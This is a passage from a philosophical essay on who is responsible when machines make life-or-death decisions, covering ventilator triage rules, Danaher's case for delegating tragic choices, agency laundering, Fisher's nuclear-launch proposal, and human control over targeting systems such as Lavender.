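Larry, the careful lorry driver who hits a child, meets both. Every driver has a duty to avoid hitting people, and he has hit someone. So the child's parents are entitled to an answer from him, even if they already know he was driving carefully. His answer can be as short as saying that he did his best and couldn't stop in time.

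This differs from strict liability, under which a person may have to pay or face punishment no matter how careful he was. Larry can clear himself of blame by showing he was careful, but he can't refuse to talk to the parents on the grounds that it had nothing to do with him.

Kiener's reasoning comes from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father can't take his children to the beach as he should have, his reason for taking them remains, so he ought to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Larry had a strong reason not to hit the child. Now that he has hit the child, the next best thing includes answering to the parents, and treating the death as somebody else's bad luck would insult them further.

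Other philosophers, such as David Shoemaker, deny that Larry is answerable for the accident, because the accident doesn't reflect his judgement about anything. Kiener doesn't claim to have decisive proof. But even if Kiener's critics are right, Larry may still have a new duty to speak to the parents, like the woman who ought to call the friend she left waiting at lunch.

If a self-driving lorry hits a child, many people may meet Kiener's two conditions. He lists engineers, testers, safety consultants, regulators, the designers of the controls, and the user. So he thinks AI leads to an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap.

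A critic could object that there might still be nobody to blame. Kiener replies that if people reliably got honest answers, it is unclear why they would also need blame, unless the answers revealed a fault. This seems fair when everybody took care. A grieving family may badly want someone to blame, but that isn't evidence that anyone was at fault.

### Two hundred ventilators

So far the harm has been something nobody wanted, like Larry's accident. The deaths in (D) are different, because the people who adopt the rule know about them beforehand.

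Suppose the hospital expects 200 cases like the original one, with chances of 20% for the first patient and 70% for the new arrival. If it leaves the first patient connected every time, it can expect 200 × 0.2 = 40 survivors. If it always moves the ventilator, it can expect 200 × 0.7 = 140. The rule saves 100 more people on average, but it doesn't save the same people:

| What moving the ventilator does | Expected cases out of 200 |
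|---|---|
| Saves the new arrival; the first patient would have died anyway | 112 |
| Makes no difference; both would have died anyway | 48 |
| Saves the new arrival and costs the first patient a life he would have kept | 28 |
| Costs the first patient a life he would have kept and saves nobody | 12 |

The last two rows add up to 40 people who would have lived if the hospital had left them alone. The exact number depends on chance, but if the cases are independent it will very probably be between 29 and 51.

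A clinician who moves one ventilator can tell herself that her patient had an 80% chance of dying anyway. The committee can't reassure itself this way, because it can be practically certain that some patients will die under its rule who would otherwise have lived, although it will never know which ones.

Not knowing who will die doesn't excuse the committee. If a shopkeeper sells 200 bottles of medicine knowing that one is poisoned, he knows enough to be responsible for the death. The committee has a justification that he lacks, because its rule saves many more people than it kills. But it still needs that justification, and it can't avoid responsibility by saying that the machine chose.

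The committee can also spend months comparing rules, consulting patients and asking what other hospitals do, while a clinician in an emergency may have minutes. So the committee has less excuse for choosing a bad rule than the clinician would have for making a bad decision.

The person at the bedside has the advantage of knowing the patient. She can see that he is doing better than his chart suggests, or hear him say that he has changed his mind. Lang and colleagues point out that even the makers of a very accurate program can't tell when, where or for whom it will be wrong. A committee can know that 2.5% of a program's diagnoses will be wrong and still be unable to prevent any of them at the bedside.

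Deciding in advance also makes it possible to justify the rule to people before they know which patient they will be. The 200 cases involve 400 patients, of whom 10% survive if the ventilator always stays where it is and 35% survive if it always moves. Someone with an equal chance of being either patient would do better under the rule. This argument is weaker for a person with chronic lung disease, who can already guess that he would be the one with the 20% chance. The clinician can repeat the argument to a patient she is about to disconnect, but he already knows which patient he is.

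The committee should consider another drawback before it adopts the rule. Once the hospital disconnects every patient with an estimated 20% chance of survival, it can no longer find out how many of them would have lived. If the true figure were 40%, the rule would cause about 80 deaths instead of 40, and the hospital couldn't tell from its own records. The rule would still prevent more deaths than it caused, but the committee would find it hard to justify never having checked the estimate against patients elsewhere.

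The rule-makers are therefore answerable in the ordinary sense, without relying on Kiener's argument. They chose to accept these deaths for the sake of the others. Because nobody can identify which 40 patients would have lived, the rule-makers owe all 200 families an explanation.

### The night the data was wrong

In one of the 200 cases, a fault in the hospital's records swaps the two patients' prognoses. The patient on the ventilator has a 70% chance of survival, and the new arrival has 20%. The chart shows the opposite, so the ventilator goes to the new arrival and the first patient dies. The move lowers the expected number of survivors from 0.7 to 0.2.

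Whoever maintains the records is answerable for the fault in every arrangement, and is to blame if it was careless. The other people's positions vary:

| Arrangement | Who else is answerable | Who else might be to blame |
|---|---|---|
| (A) The clinician decides | The clinician | The clinician, if the patient was obviously doing better than his chart said and she didn't look |
| (B) The machine recommends and she confirms | The clinician, and the people who chose and built the program | The clinician, if she confirmed out of habit when she had time to check |
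| (C) The machine acts unless she vetoes it within ten seconds | The people who built and set up the system, and probably the clinician | The hospital, for an oversight step too short to catch a mistake |
| (D) The machine acts alone | The people who adopted the rule, and those who built and installed the machine | The hospital, if it knew that records get mixed up and had no check for it |

In (A) and (B), the clinician is strictly answerable because she disconnected the patient and had a duty to protect him from mistakes like this one. She can say that the chart looked normal and that she examined him as well as she could in the time she had. If that is true, it fully clears her of blame, but the family is still entitled to hear it from her.

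Arrangement (C) is harder because she didn't do anything. Kiener leaves omissions aside, so his conditions don't settle whether failing to veto counts as contributing. But she was there to prevent errors, so she probably owes the family an account of what she saw. If ten seconds wasn't enough to notice the swap, blaming her would make her a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure she had little control over.

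In (D), a nurse who happened to be in the room contributed nothing to the death and isn't responsible for it. The hospital is more responsible than in (A), because it took on the job of catching such errors some other way when it left out the person at the bedside. If it knew that swaps happen, it can't excuse itself by saying it didn't foresee this one.

Suppose, though, that the records office took every reasonable precaution, the hospital had a good check, and the error still got through. Then nobody deserves blame in (D). If the clinician was careful, nobody deserves blame in (A) either, and no machine was involved there, so the machine didn't create this gap in blame. But it can reduce the number of people in a position to notice the error.

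### When many people each did a little

The people listed in (D) don't have to divide a fixed amount of responsibility among themselves, any more than a commander and the soldier who obeys him do. Being one of several people involved therefore doesn't by itself make someone only slightly responsible. Kiener, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, denies that responsibility is "cut up, like a pie".

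Suppose two assassins shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each assassin is fully responsible for the death. Neither can halve his guilt by bringing a second killer, because the other's presence doesn't change what he did or what he knew.

If both bullets were needed, each assassin's contribution is less clear. On one theory of causation, he contributed less to the death than in the first case, because his bullet wasn't enough on its own. On another, he contributed more, because this time the man would have lived if he hadn't fired. Kiener thinks this may affect how much blame each assassin deserves, or how strong his duty to answer is, but not whether he is answerable.

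So in (D), setting up a committee doesn't reduce the engineers' responsibility, and hiring consultants doesn't reduce the committee's. The engineers or the committee could still deserve less blame than a clinician who acted alone, but only because of what they controlled and knew.

Responsibility can still be hard to assign. Da Silva describes a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly 200 people. The official inquiry found that the company was extremely sloppy, but the courts judged no one in the company or on the ship seriously enough at fault to punish. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, because many people contribute to an outcome and it is hard to identify who is responsible.

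One reason responsibility is hard to assign is that knowledge is divided. The engineers may know that their program does badly with a rare lung disease, but not that this hospital specialises in it, while the hospital doesn't know about the program's weakness. Together they know enough to prevent a death. Whether either is to blame depends on whether it should have asked the other.

A committee's votes can have a similar effect. Da Silva discusses an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit about workers voting on a pay cut, and it is easy to adapt to a hospital. Three people will install the machine in (D) only if a majority thinks it is accurate, a majority thinks it is fair and a majority thinks it is safe. Each of them votes no on a different question:

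| | Accurate? | Fair? | Safe? | Would install it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Every question passes by two votes to one, so the hospital installs a machine that all three would have rejected. After a death, each can show that he had doubts. But they all agreed to this way of voting, and any of them could have pointed out the result before the machine went live, so each can be asked to explain why he went along with it.

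Kiener sees a practical dilemma, because it may be impossible to get an answer from everyone who contributed, but it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. One way out is for someone to volunteer. He suggests that by taking responsibility, a person gives others permission to ask her for an answer, so singling her out is no longer unfair.

Lang and colleagues want hospitals and developers to divide up the work of responding. The hospital and its staff would explain the program's recommendations to patients and answer for harm the program had already done. The developers would be responsible for anticipating errors and preventing them from happening again. People can divide this work even though they can't divide responsibility for the death.

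Volunteering has limits. Da Silva doubts that a new chief executive can genuinely apologise for something that happened before she arrived. She can explain it, pay compensation and spare the family from going from office to office. But if the committee ignored a warning about the records, her apology doesn't make its members any less to blame.

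## Would it be good to be relieved of the burden?

A physician's distress over a patient she couldn't save doesn't help the patient, so a hospital that spared her by giving the choice to a machine would seem to be doing her a kindness. Some philosophers think this relief may be worth having even if it leaves nobody responsible for the outcome. Others think people who end a life ought to find it hard, either because the difficulty holds them back or because they owe it to the person who dies.

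### Denying it, passing it on or facing it

Danaher thinks tragic choices are common, for two reasons. People value freedom, security, health and much else, and no common scale seems to measure them all, so getting more of one doesn't make up for losing another. Each person is also unique, so a physician can't fulfill her duty to one patient by treating another. Someone who doubts both claims may still be unsure how to rank the things she values, and Danaher thinks this uncertainty is enough to leave her wondering whether she chose rightly.

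This makes the argument easier to accept, but it also changes what the physician needs to be relieved of. If she is uneasy only because she is unsure, removing the unease solves the problem, but if she still owes the other patient something, she will owe it even after the unease is gone.

Danaher describes three ways in which people cope:

- *Illusionism* is denying that there is a conflict. A man may say he cares about animals while he eats factory-farmed pork. Denial keeps people cheerful and lets them get on with things, but it rewards ignorance and can collapse when somebody points out the conflict.
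- *Delegation* is getting someone or something else to choose. A doctor or an arbitrator may be better placed to decide, and a coin is at least quick. But the person who takes over the choice may suffer for it, and the person who gives it away may get out of the habit of deciding.
- *Responsibilisation* is Danaher's word for making the choice and accepting responsibility for it. It develops moral character. It also exposes people to punishment from anyone who would have chosen differently, even if there was no right answer.

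No single way of handling these choices is always best. But Danaher assumes that machines don't suffer, so delegating to one avoids the main drawback of delegating to a person, which is that the person suffers. Much of the benefit comes from agreeing to delegate before the choice is made. If everyone accepts in advance that allocating ventilators isn't the physician's job, nobody can fairly blame her afterwards for how the machine allocated them.

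### Relief that doesn't need a gap

Danaher says this relief is possible only if people accept a responsibility gap, but his example of Facebook's content moderators suggests otherwise. If software removed the most disturbing posts, the moderators wouldn't have to see them, and Facebook could still be fully responsible for what its software removed or left up.

Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar who reviewed Danaher's article for Jotwell in 2022, suggests that the argument extends to drone operators and to people who watch police body-camera footage. The same reply applies to them. An air force could use software to spare its crews hours of watching bodies, but its commanders would remain just as responsible for the strikes.

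Crootof also recalls an argument against putting steering wheels in fully autonomous cars. After a fatal crash, the person in the driver's seat would blame herself for not grabbing the wheel, even if no human could have reacted in time. The clinician who has ten seconds to veto the machine is in a similar position, and the hospital might spare her some undeserved guilt by removing her veto button. Removing it wouldn't create a gap either, because if ten seconds was never enough, she never had real control.

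Danaher's argument therefore needs a narrower kind of case, in which people suffer because they are responsible and can stop suffering only if they are no longer responsible. Hospital managers dividing a budget between illnesses may be an example. But Di Nucci's objection that managers remain responsible for decisions they delegate applies to them. Crootof herself says she will probably keep arguing for closing such gaps.

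### Why not draw lots?

People could delegate these choices without an elaborate machine. Danaher discusses three sailors on a life raft that will sink unless one of them goes overboard. They could draw lots, which is quick and spares them from judging whose life is worth most. The legal scholars Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky defend lotteries for some public decisions when the claims are equally strong and time is short.

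Danaher agrees that lotteries are sometimes right, and notes that computers are useful for running large ones. But he thinks many tragic choices need reasons. Someone dividing money between hospitals has to consider hundreds of facts, and the claims are rarely equal.

In the ventilator case, a lottery would save fewer lives. If the hospital tossed a coin between the patient with a 20% chance and the one with a 70% chance, it could expect 0.45 survivors, compared with 0.7 if it always moved the machine to the patient with the better chance. Over 200 such cases, that is 90 survivors instead of 140. A lottery makes much more sense when the two patients have the same chance. A lottery also has an advantage over a complicated program, because everybody can see how it works and nobody can suspect it of favouring the rich.

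### Hiding behind the machine

A company that wants to avoid blame can also say that the machine decided. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call this agency laundering: using a technology to obscure one's responsibility and stop others from demanding an account. Danaher discusses their example of Facebook, whose automated system let advertisers target adverts at antisemitic categories of users. Facebook promised to change the system but denied responsibility for what happened, saying the system was complex. Yet Facebook had chosen to use the system, saved money by not having people check the adverts, and earned money from them.

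Danaher has three answers. If a choice is really tragic, he thinks nobody ought to be responsible for its outcome, so there is no responsibility to launder. Some people will falsely claim that their choice was tragic, so before an organisation delegates, it should have to show openly that the choice is tragic and worth delegating. If a machine does unexpected harm, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims without anyone being liable.

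The first answer leaves out how the choice became tragic. Suppose a manager cut the budget for ventilators last year to pay for a new lobby. This year two patients need the same machine, and whoever allocates it faces a tragic choice. If everyone agreed that nobody was responsible, the manager would escape blame. An open debate about whether to delegate could expose him, but only if it also covered why the hospital was short of ventilators. The insurance fund would compensate the family without explaining the shortage.

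### Algorithms that show their working

A different objection is that machines make tragic choices harder to ignore. When a judge decides whom to release before trial, she weighs fairness against safety in her head, and nobody sees how. For a program to make that decision, someone has to define exactly what counts as fair.

Danaher's example is COMPAS, software that some American states used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Researchers then showed that several reasonable definitions of fairness can't all hold at once. Here is an invented example with two groups of 100 people:

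| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high-risk | 40 | 16 |
| Labelled high-risk and will reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Labelled high-risk but won't reoffend | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

In both groups, the label is right 75% of the time and catches 60% of future offenders. But a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get the label as one in group B. If the designers cut group A's false alarms to 5%, either the program would miss more offenders in group A or its label would be right more often for group A than for group B, so somebody has to choose which kind of unfairness to accept.

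Danaher concedes that programs can bring such choices into the open, which may make them weigh more heavily on people. But he says designers can also build a system that combines many considerations without showing how it balances them. He thinks this opacity can be an advantage in tragic choices.

This is hard to reconcile with his own conditions. He wants people to delegate only if they are confident that the machine is reliable and engages with the moral trade-offs. They could gain that confidence in an opaque program that diagnoses tumours by checking its diagnoses. But he also says tragic choices have no obviously correct answer, so there may be nothing to check an opaque program against. A hospital would have to examine how the program weighs one patient against another, so its managers would know what they were accepting.

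Danaher admits that choosing between these ways of coping is itself a kind of tragic choice, since people who delegate still lose something by not taking responsibility.

### Is it bad for people to have done wrong?

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, defend some responsibility gaps without relying on tragic choices or distress. They imagine a government deciding who is entitled to financial aid. It can employ people or an AI, and both would wrongly turn away the same number of applicants. Munch and colleagues see a reason to prefer the AI, because it is bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing. Most writers would prefer the people, so that someone is responsible for the mistakes.

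Wrongdoing can obviously be bad for wrongdoers, who may lose their jobs or feel guilty. A case adapted from the philosopher Victor Tadros is meant to show that the harm goes beyond such effects. Anna is in hospital after a fight with Dora. One of them attacked the other without justification, and the other defended herself. Their injuries are the same, neither can remember what happened, and nobody will ever find out. Anna's parents still have reason to hope that she wasn't the attacker. If that's right, having attacked Dora would make Anna's life worse even if she never suffered for it.

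In Munch and colleagues' other case, Smith and Jones screen job applications and reject black applicants. Smith enjoys it, and Jones does it out of habit. Neither is conflicted or suffering, so Danaher's argument gives no reason to replace them. But Munch and colleagues think that replacing them with an AI would be better for Smith and Jones as well as for the applicants.

An obvious reply is that people who decide well also lose something when a machine decides for them. Suppose each right decision adds 10 to the value of the decision-maker's life and each wrong one subtracts 10. Someone who is right 40% of the time averages (0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 10) = −2 per decision, so on this measure alone it would be better if a machine decided. But someone who is right 90% of the time averages +8, and would lose that by handing the decisions over.

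Munch and colleagues answer that a wrong decision may matter more than a right one. Most people would rather make two good decisions than three good ones and one racist one. If a right decision added 10 points and a wrong one subtracted 30, a person would have to be right more than 75% of the time to have a positive total. They also accept that doctors might resent losing their work for their own good. They claim only that there is one reason to favour responsibility gaps, and that other reasons may outweigh it.

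Saving someone from doing wrong is a better reason to replace the careless pharmacist than the clinician with the ventilator. If a machine had filled the syringe and made the same mistake, the patient would still have died, but the pharmacist wouldn't have killed him through laziness. That would benefit the pharmacist, though he would be just as lazy and the patient's family would be no better off. A clinician who follows a fair rule may have done nothing wrong, in which case replacing her with a machine wouldn't save her from any wrongdoing.

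### Fewer culprits, fewer defects

In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) doubts that people would lose much if they stopped blaming each other. Blame is supposed to teach people to notice moral reasons and to repair the harm they do, but it can also teach them to avoid getting caught. A driver may keep to the speed limit to avoid a fine and never think about pedestrians.

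Gogoshin takes two examples from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Toyota used to fire assembly-line workers for mistakes, so the workers hid small problems, which became big ones, and the cars were notoriously bad. The company then began to treat reported faults as useful information and to look for their causes in the process instead of the worker, and its cars became known for their quality. Air traffic control made a similar change, and according to Waller its error rate fell dramatically.

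Toyota changed other things too, so we can't tell from its history how much of the improvement came from ending blame. But it makes sense that people report more mistakes when they don't expect punishment. A clerk who had seen the hospital's records fault a week before it swapped the two patients' prognoses would have been more likely to mention it if the hospital had been run as Toyota was after it ended blame.

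This is a reason to be less harsh when holding people responsible, but not to relieve them of responsibility. Toyota's workers still had to say what had gone wrong, which is one way of being answerable. And a clinician who moves a ventilator on purpose hasn't made a mistake that a better process could prevent.

Gogoshin also wants more control before anyone uses an AI. It should serve a public need, and the people it affects should know what it does and how often it fails, and agree to its use. This is nearly the opposite of Danaher's opaque system, although neither philosopher is very worried about responsibility gaps. Someone who had agreed to a triage program on these terms could not reasonably be surprised when it took a ventilator away from a patient.

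### The codes beside George's heart

Roger Fisher, the Harvard law professor, wanted to make killing with nuclear weapons harder. He had been a pilot in the Second World War and advised both sides in the Iran hostage crisis. In March 1981, he published the essay "Preventing Nuclear War" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

An officer with a briefcase follows the American president everywhere so that the president can order a nuclear attack at any time. Fisher worried that the decision would be too abstract. In a passage reprinted by Boing Boing (2015), he imagines a president approving a numbered war plan at a staff meeting and telling someone to send a line of code letters, without anyone in the room having to mention death.

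*Why Don't We Take Nuclear Weapons Seriously?* (Galchen, 2025) describes Fisher's solution. Surgeons would put the launch code in a capsule next to a volunteer's heart. The volunteer, whom Fisher calls George, would carry a butcher knife. To launch the missiles, the president would have to kill George with his own hands. "He has to look at someone and realize what death is," Fisher wrote.

Fisher reported that friends at the Pentagon were horrified. They objected that having to kill someone would affect the president's judgment and said, "He might never push the button."

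The friends had a point, even though a president who couldn't kill one person for the sake of a launch presumably shouldn't kill tens of millions. Threatening to retaliate is supposed to stop other countries from attacking, and the threat is weaker if those countries think the president can't bring himself to carry it out. Anyone who believes that nuclear deterrence prevents wars has reason to worry about that.

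The friends also assumed that the president's judgment would be sound if he didn't have to kill George, while Fisher thought the jargon had already distorted it. A president who has only seen a plan number may feel too little, but one who has to stab a man he sees every day may think more about George than about the millions. Fisher's proposal makes the decision harder, but not in proportion to the harm, because the president would have to kill George whether he was destroying one military base or a whole country.

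It would also stop the wrong people. A decent president might hesitate even if he had to act, while a president who didn't mind stabbing George would get the codes.

### Does the weight stop people from killing?

Milgram's experiments are some evidence that the burden of harming someone restrains people, since fewer participants went to the maximum shock when the victim was closer. But nobody died in the experiments, and some participants doubted that the shocks were real.

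Writers often cite the American army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed in 1947 that no more than a quarter of infantrymen fired their weapons in combat. Some readers concluded that most soldiers can't bring themselves to kill, but the figure is weak evidence because later historians found no good record of the interviews Marshall said he had based it on.

Distance seems to make terrible things easier to approve. Galchen reports that in a 2017 survey of Americans by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, most respondents supported a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranians when 20,000 American troops were at risk. But respondents weren't asked to imagine doing the killing by hand, so the survey doesn't show how many would have changed their minds if they had been.

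Many historical cases show that the weight people feel about killing can't be relied on to stop them. In July 1942, a German police battalion of about 500 men shot some 1,500 Jews from the Polish town of Józefów. *Ordinary Men*, by the historian Christopher Browning, describes how the commander, Wilhelm Trapp, wept over his orders and let men excuse themselves before the shooting began. About a dozen did. Others later found ways to avoid shooting, and many who carried on were sick or distraught, but the killing continued all day.

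Nazi leaders saw this distress as a problem to solve. They used gas partly to spare the killers, and gave much of the battalion's later shooting to auxiliaries. The distress apparently hindered the killing, since they tried to reduce it, but it wasn't enough to stop them. For at least one of the American execution staff described earlier, the distress also wore off.

There is better evidence that people avoid causing a death even when doing nothing is more dangerous. In 1990, the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people about vaccinating a child against a disease that was sometimes fatal. Many were reluctant, even though the vaccine would kill much less often than the disease. Fear of feeling responsible may explain some of this, but people may also have thought that killing is worse than letting someone die.

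Delay is harder to trace to guilt. For a 2015 paper, Laurence Alison and colleagues studied 194 people from 14 British agencies in a two-day disaster exercise. Some teams kept looking for information they didn't need instead of choosing between bad options. This happened mainly when there was no deadline, when several agencies were involved and when they lacked a shared goal. Those are failures of organisation, and making the commanders care less wouldn't fix them.

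All this suggests that the burden makes people less willing to kill without making them much better at telling when killing is wrong. Whether that is useful depends on whether they are more likely to kill when they shouldn't or to hold back when they shouldn't. A president's reluctance to launch nuclear weapons is probably good, since launching in response to a false alarm could kill millions. But each time a clinician can't bring herself to move the ventilator to the patient with the better chance, she lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.5.

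People can also slow a decision down without making it painful. Rose McDermott, a political scientist, told Galchen that before using nuclear weapons, leaders should go through a checklist with questions such as how sure they are that an incoming attack is real. Surgeons do something similar when they mark which knee to operate on. A checklist can direct attention to the likely mistake, which George can't do, but a president can tick the boxes without thinking about them.

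### Getting out of practice

Danaher cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor on the worry that people who delegate decisions get out of the habit of making them. Vallor argues that moral judgement is a skill people acquire through practice, and that machines could take away that practice.

Researchers haven't measured whether people's moral judgement weakens when an AI takes over their decisions, but other skills may weaken in a similar way. A 2025 study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres found that doctors detected at least one growth in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before they began using an AI to spot growths, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and spotting a growth is very different from deciding who gets a ventilator.

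Practice also improves a skill most when people find out whether they were right. A doctor who misses a growth may learn about it later, but the clinician who moves a ventilator from one patient to another never learns whether the first would have lived if they had kept it. After ten such choices, she might be more confident but no better at making them.

She could still get better at other things, such as noticing that a patient is afraid, or telling a family the truth without hurting them more than necessary. She can practise these without deciding who gets the machine, as long as the hospital doesn't automate them too. The greater danger may be to the people who supervise the triage program. If nobody on staff has made a triage decision for ten years, nobody may be able to tell when the program makes an absurd one.

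### Is it worse to be killed by a machine?

Heyns also gave a reason for keeping the burden that doesn't depend on its effects. He argued that a machine wrongs the people it kills because it treats each of them as a set of data that matches a target, and because they have no chance of appealing to anyone's humanity.

The philosopher Peter Asaro made a related argument in a 2012 article on banning autonomous weapons. He thinks a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether it is justified in that particular case. A machine can check whether a target meets certain conditions, but it can't understand what it means to take a life. So he thinks people have a duty not to hand the decision to a machine, just as a court shouldn't let a machine sentence someone to death.

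Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who is also critical of such weapons, doubts that opponents should rest their case on dignity. In a 2019 article, she points out that people use the word in several senses, and that autonomous weapons aren't the only weapons that violate it. She accepts that they can violate dignity, but recommends using other arguments too, such as whether they can obey the laws of war and whether they make wars more likely.

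Asaro's comparison with other weapons is a serious problem for the argument. A gunner who shells a map reference several miles away doesn't consider the people there as individuals, and they can't appeal to him. A soldier who kills a prisoner out of hatred has thought about his victim, but this hardly respects the victim's dignity. She could reply that somebody at least considered whether to shell the map reference, but somebody also considered where to send the autonomous weapon and what it should attack.

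The argument is more convincing when attention to the individual could change the decision. A soldier may see that an enemy is trying to surrender, or that an apparent gunman is a child with a stick. If a machine can't detect such things, it wrongs people by missing facts that ought to save them. But this objection applies to machines that miss those facts, and a better machine might detect them.

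In triage, ignoring who people are can be respectful. A committee may hide patients' names and jobs so that it doesn't favour a banker over a cleaner, and nobody thinks this insults the cleaner. But learning from an alarm that his ventilator is about to stop would insult the first patient. He needs somebody to tell him why, listen to him, treat his breathlessness and stay with him. A hospital can provide or neglect this care whether a person or a machine made the decision.

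### The triage officer

Many hospitals prepared to relieve bedside clinicians of these choices by giving them to a triage officer who isn't treating the patients. A 2020 model policy from the University of Pittsburgh separates the roles to make decisions more objective, avoid conflicts of commitment, and reduce moral distress.

The second reason is that a patient wants a doctor who is on his side. If the same doctor might take away his ventilator for a stranger, the patient has a reason to hide that he is getting worse. If a triage officer makes that decision instead, the doctor can go on fighting for him, which seems good for both of them.

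But the officer may end up like a content moderator, doing distressing work so that others don't have to. Among the 200 cases in the previous section, about 40 patients would have lived if the hospital had left them on their ventilators. If one officer made all 200 decisions, she would have all 40 deaths to think about, without knowing which they were. If 50 clinicians made four decisions each, each would have less than one such death to think about, on average. It isn't obvious which is better. The officer might get used to making these decisions, or she might break down, and few hospitals used their plans fully enough to find out.

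Somebody who agrees with Fisher might want the officer to meet each patient before deciding. She might learn that a patient has begun to breathe on his own. But a patient she has met would have an unfair advantage over one still in the ambulance. It would be better for the bedside doctor to report any change and for the family to be able to appeal, so that the officer gets the facts without meeting the patients.

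Danaher's argument may support relieving her, since the choice is tragic and the distress falls on one person, but the hospital could do that by rotating the job or giving it to a team instead of using a machine. If the hospital has already adopted a rule, she mostly applies it, so she may bear less of the burden than the committee that wrote it. A machine would spare her some distress, but the hospital would need someone else to hear appeals and notice when the rule gave a ridiculous answer.

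### Predicting what a patient would want

Wendler and Rid found that relatives who decide for an unconscious patient often suffer for months. They are also often wrong about what the patient would want. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies in which patients and their relatives answered the same questions about hypothetical illnesses. The relatives predicted the patients' choices correctly 68% of the time.

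Rid and Wendler therefore proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in various conditions, and see how their answers vary with age, religion and other characteristics. When a patient couldn't speak for himself, a program would estimate what he would probably choose. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues suggested a more personal version, a language model trained on the patient's own writing, such as emails, and on his earlier treatment decisions.

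Predicting what a patient would want is very different from choosing between two patients. There is usually a fact about what the patient would have wanted, even if nobody can now ask him. Researchers can test a predictor on people who can still answer, which they can't do with a program that decides whose claim to a ventilator is stronger. So a family would have better grounds for trusting the predictor.

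The predictor could also ease the burden without creating a responsibility gap. A daughter who learns that 85% of people like her father would refuse a ventilator still has to decide, and is responsible for her decision. But she may have less reason to worry that she misjudged what he wanted. In the studies Wendler and Rid reviewed, relatives often said that knowing the patient's wishes made the decision easier.

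The predictor probably wouldn't remove the burden completely. The students in Botti's experiments felt worse for choosing, even though they were more confident in the decision. The daughter might be sure her father wanted to die and still hate being the one who said so. If she believed he was one of the other 15%, the predictor could make things worse, since she would have to overrule it.

Some critics think the statistical version is disrespectful because it treats the father as a typical Catholic or a typical 80-year-old. This is like Heyns's complaint about targets, but here the prediction is meant to help do what this particular man wanted. If his daughter knows that he changed his mind last month, she should say so and the doctors should believe her. But if she knows only his age and religion, she is guessing from the same facts as the program.

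The hospital could ask for her opinion before showing her the prediction. She would then have to think about her father first, and the doctors would hear what she knew about him before the prediction could change her mind. She might find it a comfort if the prediction matched her opinion, and if it didn't, the doctors could ask her why.

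## How do law and practice assign responsibility in emergencies?

Armies, airlines, carmakers and hospitals already share life-or-death decisions with machines. When someone dies, investigators and courts have to work out who made the decision, who could have intervened and how much time they had, and who should answer for the death.

### Approving a target and releasing a weapon

There are two main ways an army can use a machine in a decision to kill. A targeting system can list people or buildings as targets, and an officer approves each one before an attack. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone activates it. A News explains that the person who activates it may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone isn't autonomous in this sense if an operator chooses the target and decides when to fire.

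The target list resembles arrangement (B), where a clinician confirms the machine's recommendation, and the autonomous weapon resembles (D), where the machine acts alone. If an operator can stop an attack the weapon has already chosen, the arrangement is closer to (C), and a lot depends on how many seconds the operator has to stop it.

It is unclear whether anyone has used fully autonomous weapons to kill. Experts told the news agency DPA that there was no evidence of this yet, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Activists say that armies in some conflicts have already deployed drones that can strike without human help, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Outsiders can't easily settle this, because a wrecked car looks the same whether a person or a program chose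 it as a target.

### Twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Israeli target lists in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six unnamed intelligence officers told him about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. At one point it had marked about 37,000 people. One officer said he spent around 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that the target was a man, and called himself "a stamp of approval". The officers said the army had checked a sample of the names and found the system was right about 90% of the time.

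The Israeli army disputed this. It told The Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts had to examine each target independently to make sure an attack would be lawful.

The officers were anonymous, and nobody outside the army can check how long they spent on each name. The army mostly described its rules while the officers described what they did, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If 10% of the names were wrong, 3,700 people didn't belong on the list, and checking their sex would have cleared hardly any of the men among them.

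If the officer's account is accurate, he had control, because nobody would have bombed the target without his approval, but he lacked knowledge. He may still be to blame for approving names he knew he hadn't checked properly. The commanders who set the pace have less excuse than he does, because they knew the error rate and could have allowed more time.

### What would count as control?

Campaigners want the law to require "meaningful human control" over weapons, a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude arrangements in which people only press a button when a machine prompts them.

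The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more exact definition in 2018, with two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If a commander wants to spare soldiers who surrender, the weapon has to stop attacking when they do.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may hold that person responsible for the results.

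Neither condition requires anyone to approve each attack. A captain in an empty stretch of ocean might meaningfully control a gun that automatically shoots down missiles, because he knows what it will fire at and that nothing else is nearby. An officer who approves a name every 20 seconds might not control the targeting system, even though he confirms every strike.

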